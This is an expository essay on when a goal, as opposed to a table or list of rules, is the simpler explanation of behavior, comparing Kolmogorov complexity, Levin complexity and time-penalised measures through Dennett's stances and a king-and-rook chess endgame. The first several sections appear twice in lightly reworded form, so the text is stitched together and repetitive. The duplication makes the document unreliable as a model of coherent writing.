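# Counting the cost of computation when a goal is used to explain behavior

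## Describing behavior by a goal: length, running time and the choice between them

People often explain behavior by naming a goal. A chess program moves its rook because it is trying to win; a heating system switches on because its job is to keep the room at 20 degrees. The same behavior can also be explained without a goal, by a list of rules or a table that gives the response to each situation. Goal explanations are often very short, since "it plays to win" covers every position on the board. But whoever uses that explanation has to figure out which moves lead to a win, which in chess takes an enormous amount of computation. A table of moves would be huge, but looking up a move in it would take almost no time.

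Computer scientists measure the complexity of a description in several ways. Some measures count only its length, while others also count the time it takes to run. The choice of measure can determine whether a goal or a table of the behavior is the simpler explanation. It therefore matters to anyone who wants more than intuition for saying which systems pursue goals. If a system has a goal whenever the goal is the best explanation of what it does, then whether it has one can depend on the measure used.

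### Stones, thermostats and game-playing computers

The best-known version of this idea comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. In *Intentional Systems* (1971), he asked how someone playing against a chess computer might predict its next move. The player could trace the machine's physical state forward using the laws of nature, which Dennett called the physical stance. This would work in principle, but he thought it a "pointless and herculean labor". A player who knows the program could instead follow its instructions, assuming that each part works as designed (the design stance). By 1971, the best programs had become too complicated for even their designers to predict this way. The player can still take the intentional stance, which means supposing that the computer has certain information and certain goals, above all checkmate, and working out the most rational move.

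Dennett regarded the choice of stance as practical. The same person can take the intentional stance when playing against a computer, the design stance when rewriting its program and the physical stance when repairing it. On his account, a thing is an intentional system only in relation to someone who is trying to explain and predict its behavior.

Orseau, McGregor and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, set the design stance aside and turned the other two into a contrast between "devices", which one describes directly as a mapping from inputs to outputs, and "agents", which one describes by what they optimize. They start from three examples in a later chapter of Dennett's, *Intentional Systems Theory* (2007):

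- A falling stone follows a parabola. One could say that it wants to reach the ground, but then one must also explain why it takes that path and not some other. Newtonian physics gives the path directly.
- A thermostat sits on the edge. "If the temperature is below the setting, heat" and "keep the temperature close to the setting" are about equally simple.
- A game-playing computer favors the goal. Orseau and colleagues use the policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's go program. This neural network takes in a board position and gives out a move, and it plays well even without the search through possible continuations that the full program adds. A mechanical description of it is mostly a long list of arbitrary-looking numbers. "It wants to win at go" is one short sentence.

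The go example is less clear-cut than it looks. The long list of numbers produces a move right away, but the short sentence produces one only after somebody who knows go, or a program that plays it, works out what winning requires.

### The terms

A *policy* is a rule that fixes what a system does in every situation it could meet. A *trajectory* is one finite record of what the system saw and did. A thermostat's policy covers every temperature, including ones the room will never reach. A log of the thermostat's temperature readings and the times it switched the heating on or off last night is a trajectory.

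A *planner* is a procedure that takes a goal and a model of the environment and returns actions that serve the goal. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, write this as *p*(*R*) = *π*. The planner *p* takes a reward function *R*, which represents the goal by giving each action in each state a numerical score, and returns a policy *π*. Armstrong and Mindermann allow planners that plan badly, because they want to cover humans, whose planning has systematic biases.

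A *goal-plus-planner description* is a program that produces the behavior using a goal, an environment model and a planner. A *direct description* gives the behavior without planning, for example as a table or a list of reflexes. *Goal attribution* is the claim that a system behaves as it does because it pursues a stated goal.

The direct description of the thermostat is still one line when everything is written out. The goal-plus-planner description now needs the goal, a model in which heating warms the room, and a procedure that tries each action in the model and picks the better one. The goal-plus-planner description was as short as the direct one only because the reader supplied the planner and the model.

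### Measuring length

The standard measure of description length is *Kolmogorov complexity*, written *K*: the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs an object and then halts, whatever time the program takes. Two programs show the idea:

    print "0" one million times
    print "0110100010111…"   (one million coin tosses, written out)

The first program needs about 20 bits to specify the number one million, plus a small fixed amount for the loop. The second has to contain the tosses themselves, unless they happen to have a hidden pattern that allows a shorter program. This is very unlikely because there are few short programs. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008) explain in *Algorithmic Information Theory* that fewer than one sequence in 2^*k* has a program more than *k* bits shorter than itself. So the chance of saving more than 20 bits on a million fair tosses is below one in a million.

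The digits of π look as patternless as the coin tosses, yet a short program produces them, so their complexity is low. The program must do a lot of arithmetic to reach the millionth digit, but this doesn't affect *K*.

The definition depends on a programming language, and a different language will give different numbers. The *invariance theorem*, which goes back to independent work by Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin in the 1960s, limits how different. For any two general-purpose languages there is a constant *C* such that, for every string *x*,

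|*K*₁(*x*) − *K*₂(*x*)| ≤ *C*.

Putting a Java compiler written in LISP in front of the shortest Java program that prints *x* gives a LISP program that prints *x*. The LISP program is longer than the Java program only by the length of the compiler, which is the same for every *x*. Swapping the languages proves the bound in the other direction.

The constant hardly matters for long strings, but it can outweigh everything else for short ones, and Grünwald and Vitányi say that a statement giving the exact complexity of a single string is not very meaningful. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that *C* can be arbitrarily large, since one could design a language in which a favorite explanation is the single symbol 0. The thermostat's two descriptions are each about a line long, so a difference of a few bits between them could reflect only the choice of language.

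There is also no program that computes *K* for every string. One can find shorter and shorter programs for a given string, but in general one cannot know whether the shortest has been found. In practice people use the length of an ordinary compression program's output as an estimate.

### What happens when time is free

The compiler trick works for planners too. Write a planner and an environment model once, as a program of *L* bits. Put this program in front of any goal *g*, and the whole thing is a program for the policy that is optimal for *g*. Therefore

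*K*(optimal policy for *g*) ≤ length of *g* + *L* + a small constant.

Suppose, for illustration, that the planner and model take 10,000 bits and the goal takes 100. Then the policy's shortest program is at most about 10,100 bits long, whether the policy covers a thousand situations or more situations than there are atoms in the Earth. A table listing the policy's action in each situation would grow with the number of situations.

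Orseau and colleagues applied this to telling agents from devices. If computing time is ignored, the set of all possible device programs already contains an interpreter for every agent, so describing an agent as a device adds at most the length of the interpreter to the description. In the made-up example, calling the system an agent can save at most about 10,000 bits, a limit set by the size of the planner rather than by anything about the system.

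A program with a planner inside it isn't a direct description, but length alone gives no reason to exclude it. The program takes in situations and gives out actions, which is all that Orseau and colleagues require of a device. Unlike a table or a set of reflexes, however, it may be extremely slow, and a penalty on running time would then count against it. Orseau and colleagues note that a *speed prior*, which assigns lower probability to data that take long to compute, greatly weakens the invariance theorem.

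A policy can also be converted into a goal. Armstrong and Mindermann show that for any policy *π*, one can define a reward of 1 for doing what *π* does and 0 for doing anything else. A planner that always picks the action with the highest immediate reward then reproduces *π* exactly. In this sense the stone wants, at every moment, to be where Newton's laws put it. This goal is barely longer than the policy, since it is the policy plus a few words. They also show that flipping the sign of both the goal and the planner leaves behavior unchanged and adds almost nothing to the length of the description. A thermostat that wants a comfortable room and acts sensibly behaves the same as one that wants an uncomfortable room and always picks the worst available action for that goal.

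Penalizing running time doesn't rule out these trivial goals, as Armstrong and Mindermann argue in an appendix. A planner that can read the goal's source code can recognize the form "reward for doing what *π* does", run *π* once and copy the answer, instead of running *π* for every action it considers to find the rewarded one. This adds very little time. The proof is only a sketch, but the trick is simple and I see no way around it short of forbidding planners from reading the code of their goals. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that simplicity of any kind doesn't seem to be enough to identify a person's real preferences from behavior, and that one needs further assumptions about what a reasonable goal looks like.

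## Describing behavior by a goal: length, running time and the choice between them

People often explain behavior by naming a goal. A chess program moves its rook because it is trying to win, and a heating system switches on because its job is to keep the room at 20 degrees. The same behavior can also be explained without a goal, for example by a list of rules or a table that gives the response to each situation. Goal explanations are often very short, since "it plays to win" covers every position on the board. But anyone who uses one to predict a move has to figure out which moves lead to a win, and in chess that takes an enormous amount of computation. A table of moves would be huge, but looking up a move in it would take almost no time.

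Some measures of a description's complexity count only its length, while others also count the time it takes to run. Depending on the measure, either the goal or the table can be the simpler explanation of the same behavior. The choice of measure matters to anyone who wants more than intuition for saying which systems pursue goals. If a system has a goal whenever the goal is the best explanation of what it does, then whether it has one depends on how "best" is defined.

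### Stones, thermostats and game-playing computers

The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave the best-known version of this idea in *Intentional Systems* (1971), where he asked how someone playing against a chess computer might predict its next move. The player could take the physical stance, tracing the machine's physical state forward by the laws of nature. This would work in principle, but Dennett thought it a "pointless and herculean labor". A player who knows the program could instead take the design stance, following its instructions and assuming that each part works as intended. By 1971 the best programs had grown too complicated for even their designers to do this. The player can still take the intentional stance, which means assuming that the computer has certain information and certain goals, above all checkmate, and working out the most rational move.

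Dennett regarded the choice of stance as practical. The same person can take the intentional stance when playing against a computer, the design stance when rewriting its program and the physical stance when repairing it. On his account, a thing is an intentional system only in relation to someone who is trying to explain and predict it.

Orseau, McGregor and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, set the design stance aside and turned the other two into a contrast between "devices", which one describes directly as a mapping from inputs to outputs, and "agents", which one describes by what they optimize. They start from three examples in a later chapter of Dennett's, *Intentional Systems Theory* (2007):

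- A falling stone follows a parabola. One could say that it wants to reach the ground, but then one must also explain why it takes that path and not some other. Newtonian physics gives the path directly.
- A thermostat sits on the edge. "If the temperature is below the setting, heat" and "keep the temperature close to the setting" are about equally simple.
- A game-playing computer favors the goal. Orseau and colleagues use the policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's go program. This neural network takes in a board position and gives out a move, and it plays well even without the search through possible continuations that the full program adds. A mechanical description of it is mostly a long list of arbitrary-looking numbers. "It wants to win at go" is one short sentence.

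The go example is less clear-cut than it looks. The long list of numbers produces a move right away, but the short sentence produces one only after somebody who knows go, or a program that plays it, works out what winning requires.

### The terms

A *policy* is a rule that specifies what a system does in every situation it could encounter. A *trajectory* is one finite record of what the system observed and did. A thermostat's policy covers every temperature, including ones the room will never reach. Its log of last night's temperature readings and when it turned the heat on or off is a trajectory.

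A *planner* is a procedure that takes a goal and a model of the environment and returns actions that serve the goal. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, write this as *p*(*R*) = *π*, where the planner *p* turns the reward function *R* into the policy *π*. The reward function represents the goal by giving a numerical score to each action in each state. Armstrong and Mindermann include planners that choose poor actions so that the definition covers humans, whose planning has systematic biases.

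A *goal-plus-planner description* is a program that produces a system's behavior from a goal, an environment model and a planner. A *direct description* gives the behavior without planning, for example as a table or a list of reflexes. *Goal attribution* is the claim that a system behaves as it does because it pursues a stated goal.

The direct description of the thermostat is still one line when written out in full. The goal-plus-planner description is longer, because it must include the goal, a model in which heating warms the room, and a planner that tries each action in the model and picks the better one. It was as short as the direct description only because the reader supplied the model and the planner.

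### Measuring length

The standard measure of description length is *Kolmogorov complexity*, or *K*: the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs an object and then halts, whatever time the program takes. Two programs show the idea:

    print "0" one million times
    print "0110100010111…"   (one million coin tosses, written out)

The program for the zeros has to specify the number one million, which takes about 20 bits, plus a small fixed amount for the loop. The program for the coin tosses has to contain the tosses themselves, unless they happen to have a pattern that allows a shorter program, which is very unlikely. Grünwald and Vitányi explain in *Algorithmic Information Theory* (2008) that there are too few short programs for most sequences to have one. Fewer than one sequence in 2^*k* has a program more than *k* bits shorter than itself, so the chance of saving more than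 20 bits on a million fair tosses is below one in a million.

The digits of π look as patternless as the coin tosses, but a short program produces them, so their complexity is low. The program must do a lot of arithmetic to reach the millionth digit, but this doesn't affect *K*.

The definition depends on a programming language, and a different language will give different numbers. The *invariance theorem*, which goes back to independent work by Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin in the 1960s, limits how different. For any two general-purpose languages there is a constant *C* such that, for every string *x*,

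|*K*₁(*x*) − *K*₂(*x*)| ≤ *C*.

The proof starts with the shortest Java program that prints *x*. Putting a Java compiler written in LISP in front of it gives a LISP program that prints *x*. This program is longer than the Java program only by the length of the compiler, which is the same for every *x*. Swapping the languages gives the bound in the other direction.

The constant *C* hardly matters for long strings, but for short ones it can outweigh everything else. Grünwald and Vitányi say that a statement giving the exact complexity of a single string is not very meaningful. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that *C* can be arbitrarily large, since one could design a language in which a favorite explanation is the single symbol 0. The thermostat's two descriptions are only a line or so each, so a difference of a few bits between them could come entirely from the choice of language.

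There is also no program that computes *K* for every string. One can search for shorter programs that produce a given string, but in general one cannot know when the shortest has been found. In practice, people estimate *K* by the length of an ordinary compression program's output.

### What happens when time is free

The compiler trick works for planners too. Write a planner and an environment model once, as a program of *L* bits. Put this program in front of any goal *g*, and the whole thing is a program for the policy that is optimal for *g*. Therefore

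*K*(optimal policy for *g*) ≤ length of *g* + *L* + a small constant.

Suppose, for example, that the planner and model take 10,000 bits and the goal takes 100. Then the shortest program for the policy is at most about 10,100 bits, however many situations the policy covers. A written-out table of the policy would grow with the number of situations.

Orseau and colleagues applied this to telling agents from devices. If one ignores computing time, the set of all possible device programs already contains an interpreter for every agent, so describing an agent as a device adds at most the length of the interpreter to the description. In the made-up example, calling the system an agent can save at most about 10,000 bits, and this limit depends on the size of the planner and the model, whatever the system is.

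A program with a planner inside it isn't a direct description, but length alone gives no reason to exclude it. The program takes in situations and gives out actions, which is all that Orseau and colleagues require of a device. Unlike a table or a set of reflexes, it may be extremely slow, and a penalty on running time would then count against it. Orseau and colleagues note that a *speed prior*, a probability assignment that gives less weight to data that take long to compute, greatly weakens the invariance theorem.

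A policy can also be converted into a goal. Armstrong and Mindermann show that for any policy *π*, one can define a reward of 1 for doing what *π* does and 0 for doing anything else. A planner that always picks the action with the highest immediate reward then reproduces *π*. In this sense, a stone can be described as wanting, at every moment, to be where Newton's laws put it. This goal takes only a few more words to describe than the policy, because it contains the policy. Armstrong and Mindermann also show that flipping the sign of both the goal and the planner leaves behavior unchanged and adds almost no length. For example, a thermostat's behavior is the same whether we describe it as wanting a comfortable room and acting sensibly, or as wanting an uncomfortable room and always picking the worst available action for that goal.

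Armstrong and Mindermann argue in an appendix that penalizing running time doesn't rule out these trivial goals. If the planner can read the goal's source code, it can recognize the form "reward for doing what *π* does", run *π* once and copy the answer, which adds very little time. They only sketch the proof, and it depends on this access to the code. Without it, the planner would have to run *π* once for every action it considers to find the rewarded one. They conclude that simplicity of any kind seems unable to identify a person's real preferences from behavior, and that one needs further assumptions about what a reasonable goal looks like.

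A goal of this sort doesn't shorten the description, though, because it contains the entire policy. Goal attribution becomes interesting when the goal is much shorter than any table or list of reflexes, as "win at go" is. Deriving behavior from such a goal requires planning, so it matters whether we count the computation that planning uses.

### Short and slow against long and fast

Choosing between descriptions of behavior means deciding whether a short one that needs vast computation is better than a longer one that runs quickly. For example, the rules of chess and an instruction to examine every continuation to the end of the game describe perfect play in a few pages, but no computer could finish choosing the opening move this way.

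A short description can still be a good one if it takes a long time to run, just as physicists don't reject a law because its consequences are hard to calculate. But an explanation that nobody can run can't be used to make predictions. Dennett recognized this problem in 1971, noting that a chess player may fail to predict a computer's move simply because he is worse than the computer at finding the best one. Which consideration matters more depends on three choices that people often make without saying so.

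One choice is whether to describe a trajectory or a policy. In a typical chess position a player has around 30 legal moves, so it takes about 5 bits to specify the move made and about 200 bits to specify a player's 40 moves in one game. No chess planner is that short, so the list of moves is the shorter description of a single game unless one ignores the planner's length. A policy has to cover every position, which makes a list impractically long. Orseau and colleagues work from trajectories, which are what an observer sees. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows the whole policy, which is more than a real observer would know, so their negative result is stronger. The choice also affects how one counts running time. A planner that needs a second per position is quick if one counts the time for a single answer and extremely slow if one counts the time to write out the answers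 for all positions.

One must also choose whether to count the computation done by the system, its maker or the observer. AlphaGo's policy network does a modest amount of computation per move, but its makers used a great deal to train it. Computation done once, before the system acts, is called *precomputation*. An observer who knows only that the network's goal is to win at go has to find good moves without the network's help. Dennett's account emphasizes the observer's computation, and Orseau and colleagues suggest that one could make the prior depend on the observer's computing limits and background knowledge.

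Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, leave out both the observer's effort and the question of which stance predicts better. They ask whether one can consistently read a system's internal states as beliefs that change according to Bayes' rule, and its actions as the best ones given those beliefs and some goal. This test requires knowing the system's internal workings, and it excludes systems whose reasoning is only approximately Bayesian. But internal workings can settle questions that behavior leaves open. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice calling a bet in a poker game against Bob. She may want his money and have judged from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter him by losing and have judged from his confident manner that he has the better hand. The call is the same in both cases, but one could tell from the algorithm behind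 it which motive she had, provided one can work out what its variables stand for.

The last choice is the *time price*, meaning how many bits of description one is willing to pay to avoid a given amount of computation. Kolmogorov complexity sets it at zero. Levin complexity charges one bit for each doubling of running time, and a harsher measure that Armstrong and Mindermann also consider charges one bit for every step. Here is what these prices do to an invented pair of descriptions of the same behavior:

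| Time price | Goal plus planner (1,000 bits, 2^60 steps) | Table (1,000,000 bits, 1,000 steps) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| One bit per doubling | 1,060 | about 1,000,010 |
| One bit per step | about 10^18 | 1,001,000 |

If each doubling of the running time adds one bit, the planner could run for 2^999,000 steps, far more than any physical computer could perform, and still beat the table. If each step adds one bit, the planner loses once it needs more than a million steps, which an ordinary laptop performs in about a millisecond.

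## A chess endgame: storing the best moves or recomputing them

The last comparison used an invented planner and table. A small chess endgame allows the same comparison with mostly real numbers. White has a king and a rook, Black has only a king, and White can force checkmate from most positions. The direct description is a table of White's best moves, and the goal-plus-planner description is a program that computes them from the rules of chess and the goal of checkmate.

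### Levin complexity

*Levin complexity*, which charges one bit for each doubling of running time, is written *Kt* and defined as

*Kt*(*x*) = min over *p* of [ |*p*| + log₂ *t*(*p*, *x*) ].

Here *p* ranges over the programs that output *x*, |*p*| is the length of *p* in bits, and *t*(*p*, *x*) is the number of steps *p* takes to output *x*. Leonid Levin, a student of Kolmogorov's, developed the measure in the early 1970s, as Allender recounts in *Ker-I Ko and the Study of Resource-Bounded Kolmogorov Complexity*. He did not publish the definition until 1984, in *Randomness Conservation Inequalities; Information and Independence in Mathematical Theories*. That paper uses natural logarithms, which changes only the unit.

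Running time is counted by its logarithm because a program needs time to search for information it doesn't contain. Suppose a lock has 20 switches, each up or down, and a program must output the setting that opens it. One program contains the setting, which takes 20 bits. Another tests all 2^20 settings, about a million. If testing a setting takes only a few bits of code, the searching program is about 20 bits shorter and runs about a million times as long. The extra running time adds log₂ 2^20 = 20 bits, so the two programs' totals are about equal.

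Levin came to this through a Soviet dispute about brute-force search. In *Hardness of Search Problems*, he recalls that Sergei Yablonsky, a powerful science official, claimed his 1959 theorem showed that some search problems need exponential time, and that Kolmogorov disputed this, sometimes sharply. In a two-page paper, *Universal Sequential Search Problems* (1973), Levin stated without proof that every search problem whose solutions are quick to check has a best algorithm, which no other algorithm can beat by more than a constant factor, apart from a small added term.

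The algorithm is now called universal search. Hutter (2007), in *Algorithmic Information Theory: a brief non-technical guide to the field*, introduces it with two algorithms. Someone who doesn't know which is faster can alternate between them and stop when either finishes, which takes at most twice as long as running the faster one. Universal search does this with all programs. It gives each program *p* a share 2^−|*p*| of the time, checks every output, and stops at the first correct one. A 20-bit program that needs 1,000 steps gets about one step in a million, so universal search reaches its output after about a billion steps. Under *Kt*, the program scores 20 + log₂ 1,000, or about 30, and 2^30 is about a billion. *Kt* is therefore the logarithm of the time universal search takes to find *x*, not counting the time spent checking outputs. One version of the speed prior is built on *Kt* in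 the same way.

This also shows how large the "constant factor" can be. *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (2017) gives it as 2 to the power of the length of the fastest program. For a 10,000-bit program, the factor has more than 3,000 digits, and Hutter says that such huge constants make the method inapplicable in its simple form. Unlike *K*, *Kt* can be computed in principle, but the computation would take far too long for anything like a chess program. In practice, one writes down a particular description and adds its length to the logarithm of its running time, which gives an upper bound on *Kt*.

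### King and rook against king

There are 64³ = 262,144 ways to place three pieces on a chessboard, including illegal placements such as two pieces on one square. White's king has at most 8 moves and the rook at most 14, so 5 bits are enough to name any move. The policy is a string that lists White's best move for each placement in a fixed order. It has 262,144 × 5 = 1,310,720 bits, about 160 kilobytes. A program that contains this string and prints it takes a little over a million steps, which adds about 20 bits. The table's *Kt* is therefore about 1,310,740 bits.

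The alternative is a program that generates the table by backward analysis. Bain and van Hoff (1994), in *Chess Endgame Database for White King and Rook against Black King (KRK)*, did this at the Turing Institute in Glasgow. If one counts rotations and mirror images of a position once, 28,056 positions remain in which Black is to move. In 27 of them, Black is already checkmated. Backward analysis starts from these and works as follows:

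1. Mark every position with White to move in which some move leads to a checkmate.
2. Mark every position with Black to move in which all of Black's legal moves lead to a position marked in step 1. There are 78 of these, and White mates on the next move in each.
3. Repeat both steps from the newly marked positions until there is nothing left to mark.

The last 390 winning positions, in which White needs 16 moves, are found in round 16. The remaining 2,796 positions are draws, typically because Black can take the rook. Once every position has a number, White's best move is the one that leads to the position with the lowest number.

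The cost of this generator depends on two assumptions. One is that the rules for these pieces, the definition of checkmate and the backward procedure fit into 10,000 bits, or 1,250 characters of very compact code. The other is that the analysis takes 10^8 steps. That is roughly what one gets from 262,144 placements, two sides to move, 17 passes over the board and up to 15 moves per position. With these figures the generator costs

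10,000 + log₂ 10^8 ≈ 10,027 bits.

The program's total, in bits, is about 130 times smaller than the table's. It would stay smaller unless the assumptions were very wrong. If the analysis took a thousand times as many steps, the total would rise by 10 bits, and a program five times as long would still be far shorter than the table.

The table is shorter if it stores the number of moves to mate for each of the 28,056 positions instead of the best move. Some numbers are much more common than others, and Bain and van Hoff's counts imply that an ideal code needs about 3.5 bits per position, or about 98,000 bits in all. That is still ten times the length of the generator. A player using this table also has to plan a little, trying each legal move and taking the one that leads to the lowest number, so the table is no longer a purely direct description.

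A list of rules would be another direct description. Bain and van Hoff report that Foil, Ross Quinlan's program for learning logical rules from examples, learned to sort every position correctly by depth of win. They also say that learning programs typically find complex rules for this endgame, so a rule list much shorter than the generator seems unlikely.

### Charging more for time

Under *Kt*, the 10^8 steps of analysis add 27 bits, about as much as four characters of text. Someone who thinks this is too little could instead add a fixed λ bits per step. The generator's total is then 10,000 + 10^8 λ bits, and the table's is about 1,310,720 + 1.3 × 10^6 λ. The two are equal when λ is about 0.013, or one bit for every 76 steps. When λ is larger, the table has the smaller total. At one bit per step, the table's total is about 2.6 million bits and the generator's is about 100 million.

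The break-even value of λ depends on every estimate used to calculate it. For the compact 98,000-bit table it is about 0.0009 bits per step, and if the analysis takes ten times as many steps, it falls to a tenth of that. There is no obvious reason to choose any particular λ, whereas the weight *Kt* gives to running time is at least based on how long it takes to search for programs.

*Power from Random Strings* (Allender, Buhrman and colleagues, 2005) studies a measure called KT, which adds a full bit to a program's length for each step it counts. A program that prints a whole string *x* needs at least one step per bit, so counting all its steps would always give a total larger than the string's length. KT therefore counts only the steps needed to produce any single bit on request. The program receives the number *i* and must return the *i*th bit of *x*.

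Looking up a table entry by its address takes a few dozen steps, so the table's total under KT stays at about 1.31 million bits. The generator has no quick way to produce a single entry. Bain and van Hoff write that working out the positions independently would be prohibitive, and that they therefore generated all of them in a single process. The generator must do the whole analysis before it can give one move, so its total is about 100 million bits, roughly 76 times the table's. The compact table may have a lower total than either, since it adds only a short calculation to each lookup.

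Another variant, which *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) defines alongside *Kt*, sets a time limit and takes the shortest program that finishes within it. The generator is the shortest description if the limit is above 10^8 steps, but a lower limit rules it out and leaves the much longer table. Allender and colleagues warn that the value of this measure can change hugely with the choice of universal machine. In the endgame, a slightly slower machine could push the generator past the limit and raise the policy's complexity from 10,000 bits to 98,000 or more. Changing the machine alters *Kt* by at most a logarithmic term. KT is more sensitive and can change by a constant factor and a logarithm.

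Counting memory gives a different result. Allender and colleagues define a measure called KS, which adds the amount of memory a program uses to the program's length. Backward analysis has to store a value for every position. A program that searches forward, trying each White move, each Black reply and so on, only needs to store the line of play it is currently examining. Its KS would be low, but it would take far too long to run. With at most 22 moves for White and 8 for Black, there are up to 176 combinations per move, and 176^16, or about 10^36, over 16 moves. A machine doing 10^18 steps per second would need around 30 billion years.

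*Kt* gives little weight to the difference in running time between these two planners. Running time adds log₂ 10^36 ≈ 120 bits for the forward search and 27 bits for the backward analysis. If the code for the forward search is 93 bits shorter, which is about a dozen characters, the forward search has the lower *Kt*, even though it would take longer than the age of the universe to choose a move.

### Explaining one game

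So far the thing to explain has been White's whole policy. For the trajectory of a single game, a plain list of moves is again the cheapest description. In a win of 16 moves, White's moves take 16 × 5 = 80 bits, taking Black's moves as given, and the list wins under every measure:

| Cost in bits | Table of all positions | Generator | White's moves in one 16-move win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length only | 1,310,720 | 10,000 | 80 |
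| *Kt* (one bit per doubling of time) | 1,310,740 | 10,027 | 86 |
| One bit per step | 2.6 million | 100 million | 160 |
| KT (time for a single bit) | 1.31 million | 100 million | about 90 |

The list grows with every game, while the generator stays the same size. Under *Kt*, the generator becomes the better explanation after about 125 games of 16 moves. The average over all won positions in Bain and van Hoff's database is only 11.5 moves, and at that length it takes about 175 games. If each step counts as a full bit, the generator is never the best explanation. The list is best for about the first 16,000 games of 16 moves, and the table is best after that.

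The count also changes if White often has several equally fast ways to win, because the goal of mating as quickly as possible doesn't determine which one White chooses. If White has two equally good moves on average, an explanation by goal needs one extra bit per move to specify which was played. It then saves 4 bits per move instead of 5, and the break-even point under *Kt* rises to about 157 games. If White always plays the first such move in some fixed order, a few extra bits in the program are enough to specify the choice in every game.

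A chess player would not need 125 games to see that White is trying to give checkmate. The player probably already has the rules and a planner, as the reader did for the thermostat, so the description doesn't have to include them. Levin's 1984 paper defines a conditional form of *Kt* for this kind of case, *Kt*(*x*/*y*), which gives the program *y* without counting its length. Let *y* contain the rules of chess and a planner, and suppose that "mate as fast as possible" takes 100 bits to state. The goal then takes about 127 bits including running time, which is more than the moves of one 16-move game and less than the moves of two. The 27 bits for time are now about a fifth of the total, so running time matters much more to an observer who already has a planner than to one who has to describe everything from scratch.

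### Endgame tables in 2026

Chess programmers store tables for much larger endgames because recomputing them is so slow. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Syzygy Bases*, the most widely used set takes 939 megabytes for positions with three to five pieces, 149 gigabytes for six and 16.7 terabytes for seven. There are about 4.2 × 10^14 legal positions with seven pieces, so the seven-piece tables use about a third of a bit per position, compared with the 5 bits assumed for the rook endgame. They are this small partly because they mostly store results and distances instead of moves, and partly because they are compressed.

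Full tables for eight pieces don't exist. In February 2026, the chess site Lichess put a partial set online (*Op1*), covering positions where at least one white pawn and one black pawn face each other on the same file. It takes 63 terabytes and holds about 5 × 10^14 positions, 1.3 percent of all legal eight-piece positions. At the same density, a complete set would take around 5 petabytes, and Lichess says it doesn't expect full tables soon. In the forum thread *Tablebase suggestion* (2026), a developer of table software puts the largest uncompressed eight-piece tables without pawns at 37.2 terabytes each.

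Lichess's tables work like the compact table for the rook endgame. They store the number of moves to checkmate or to a capture or promotion that keeps the win. To suggest a move, the server looks up the position after each legal move and compares them. It still uses the goal, in the rule that a winning player should make the distance as small as possible, but because of the precomputation it has to plan only one move ahead.

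The Lichess article also mentions FinalGen, a program Pedro Pérez Romero developed in 2012, which solves some pawn endgames by generating the analysis from scratch for each position. It was the first program to settle a famous position from the 1984 world championship match between Karpov and Kasparov. Analyzing complicated endgames with it took players a lot of effort, whereas the new tables give an answer instantly.

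Storing the tables may help little in practical play. In the same forum thread, one user reported 50,000 fast games between the engine Stockfish with and without tables for up to six pieces. The version without tables scored 49.82 percent. The difference is within the margin of error, so the engine's own search either recovers most of what the tables contain or rarely reaches positions where they decide the game.

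An extra piece multiplies the number of positions by about 100, and the table's size and the work of generating it grow by a similar factor. Under *Kt*, this adds less than 7 bits to the generator's total while the table becomes about 100 times as large, so the generator's advantage grows with every piece. If each step instead adds a fixed number of bits, both totals grow together. They are equal when the number of bits per step is roughly the number of bits the table needs per position divided by the number of steps the analysis needs per position. Neither of those quantities depends much on how many positions there are, so making the game bigger helps the goal under *Kt* but does very little for it when each step adds a fixed number of bits.

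### The whole game

For all of chess, both the table and the search would be too large for any computer. The computer scientist John Tromp estimated the number of legal positions from a random sample of 2 million in *The number of legal chess positions is ~ 4.8 * 10^44*. A table with 5 bits per position would need about 2.4 × 10^45 bits. The usual figure for the number of games is Claude Shannon's 1949 estimate of at least 10^120, retold in The Spectator Australia's *It's a knockout* (2024). If each player has 30 choices per turn, there are roughly 1,000 ways for both sides to move once, and so about 1,000^40 = 10^120 possible games of 40 moves. Shannon concluded that a perfect solution by brute force was infeasible.

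Under *Kt*, searching all 10^120 possible games to the end adds log₂ 10^120 ≈ 399 bits. Writing down a single game adds almost the same amount, since 80 moves at 5 bits each come to 400 bits. The two amounts match because recording a choice among 30 moves takes about 5 bits, while finding it by trial and error takes 30 attempts, and log₂ 30 is also about 5.

Popular Science's *FYI* (2010) gives a much larger estimate, 10^100,000, for the number of all possible games, including those far longer than anyone would play. Searching all of them would count as about 332,000 bits, still only a quarter of the count for the plain table for king and rook against king, which fits on a floppy disk.

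### How hard planning is

Complexity theorists have shown that planning is hard in general, and their results help explain why *Kt* gives little weight to the time it takes. If a plan is short and easy to check, finding one is a search problem of the kind that Levin studied in 1973. He showed that six such problems, including finding a mapping between two networks and deciding whether a logical formula can be false, are as hard as any problem of this kind. He could not prove that any of them takes exponential time. Results on other kinds of planning are stronger. Tom Bylander proved in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* (1994) that deciding whether a plan exists, in a standard formalism for planning, is as hard as any problem solvable with a moderate amount of memory. Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that perfect play in chess, on boards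 of any size, requires exponential time.

These results describe how the work grows with the size of the problem. For a board of fixed size, there is always a finite table that gives the right move, and looking up a move is fast. Fraenkel and Lichtenstein's theorem shows only that no single program plays perfectly and quickly on boards of every size, so it can't show that a particular chess policy has no quick description.

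Allender and colleagues proved a theorem that connects this to *Kt*. Suppose a computer can consult a solver for problems solvable in exponential time, and each consultation counts only as the time needed to write down the question. The KT complexity of a string on this computer equals its ordinary *Kt* complexity, up to a constant factor. Chess on boards of any size is such a problem, because it can be solved by working backward through all positions, whose number grows exponentially with the size of the board. So *Kt* measures how complex a policy would be without counting the computation for this sort of planning. The same theorem shows that Kolmogorov complexity equals KT complexity, up to a logarithmic factor, when the solver can tell whether any given program ever halts.

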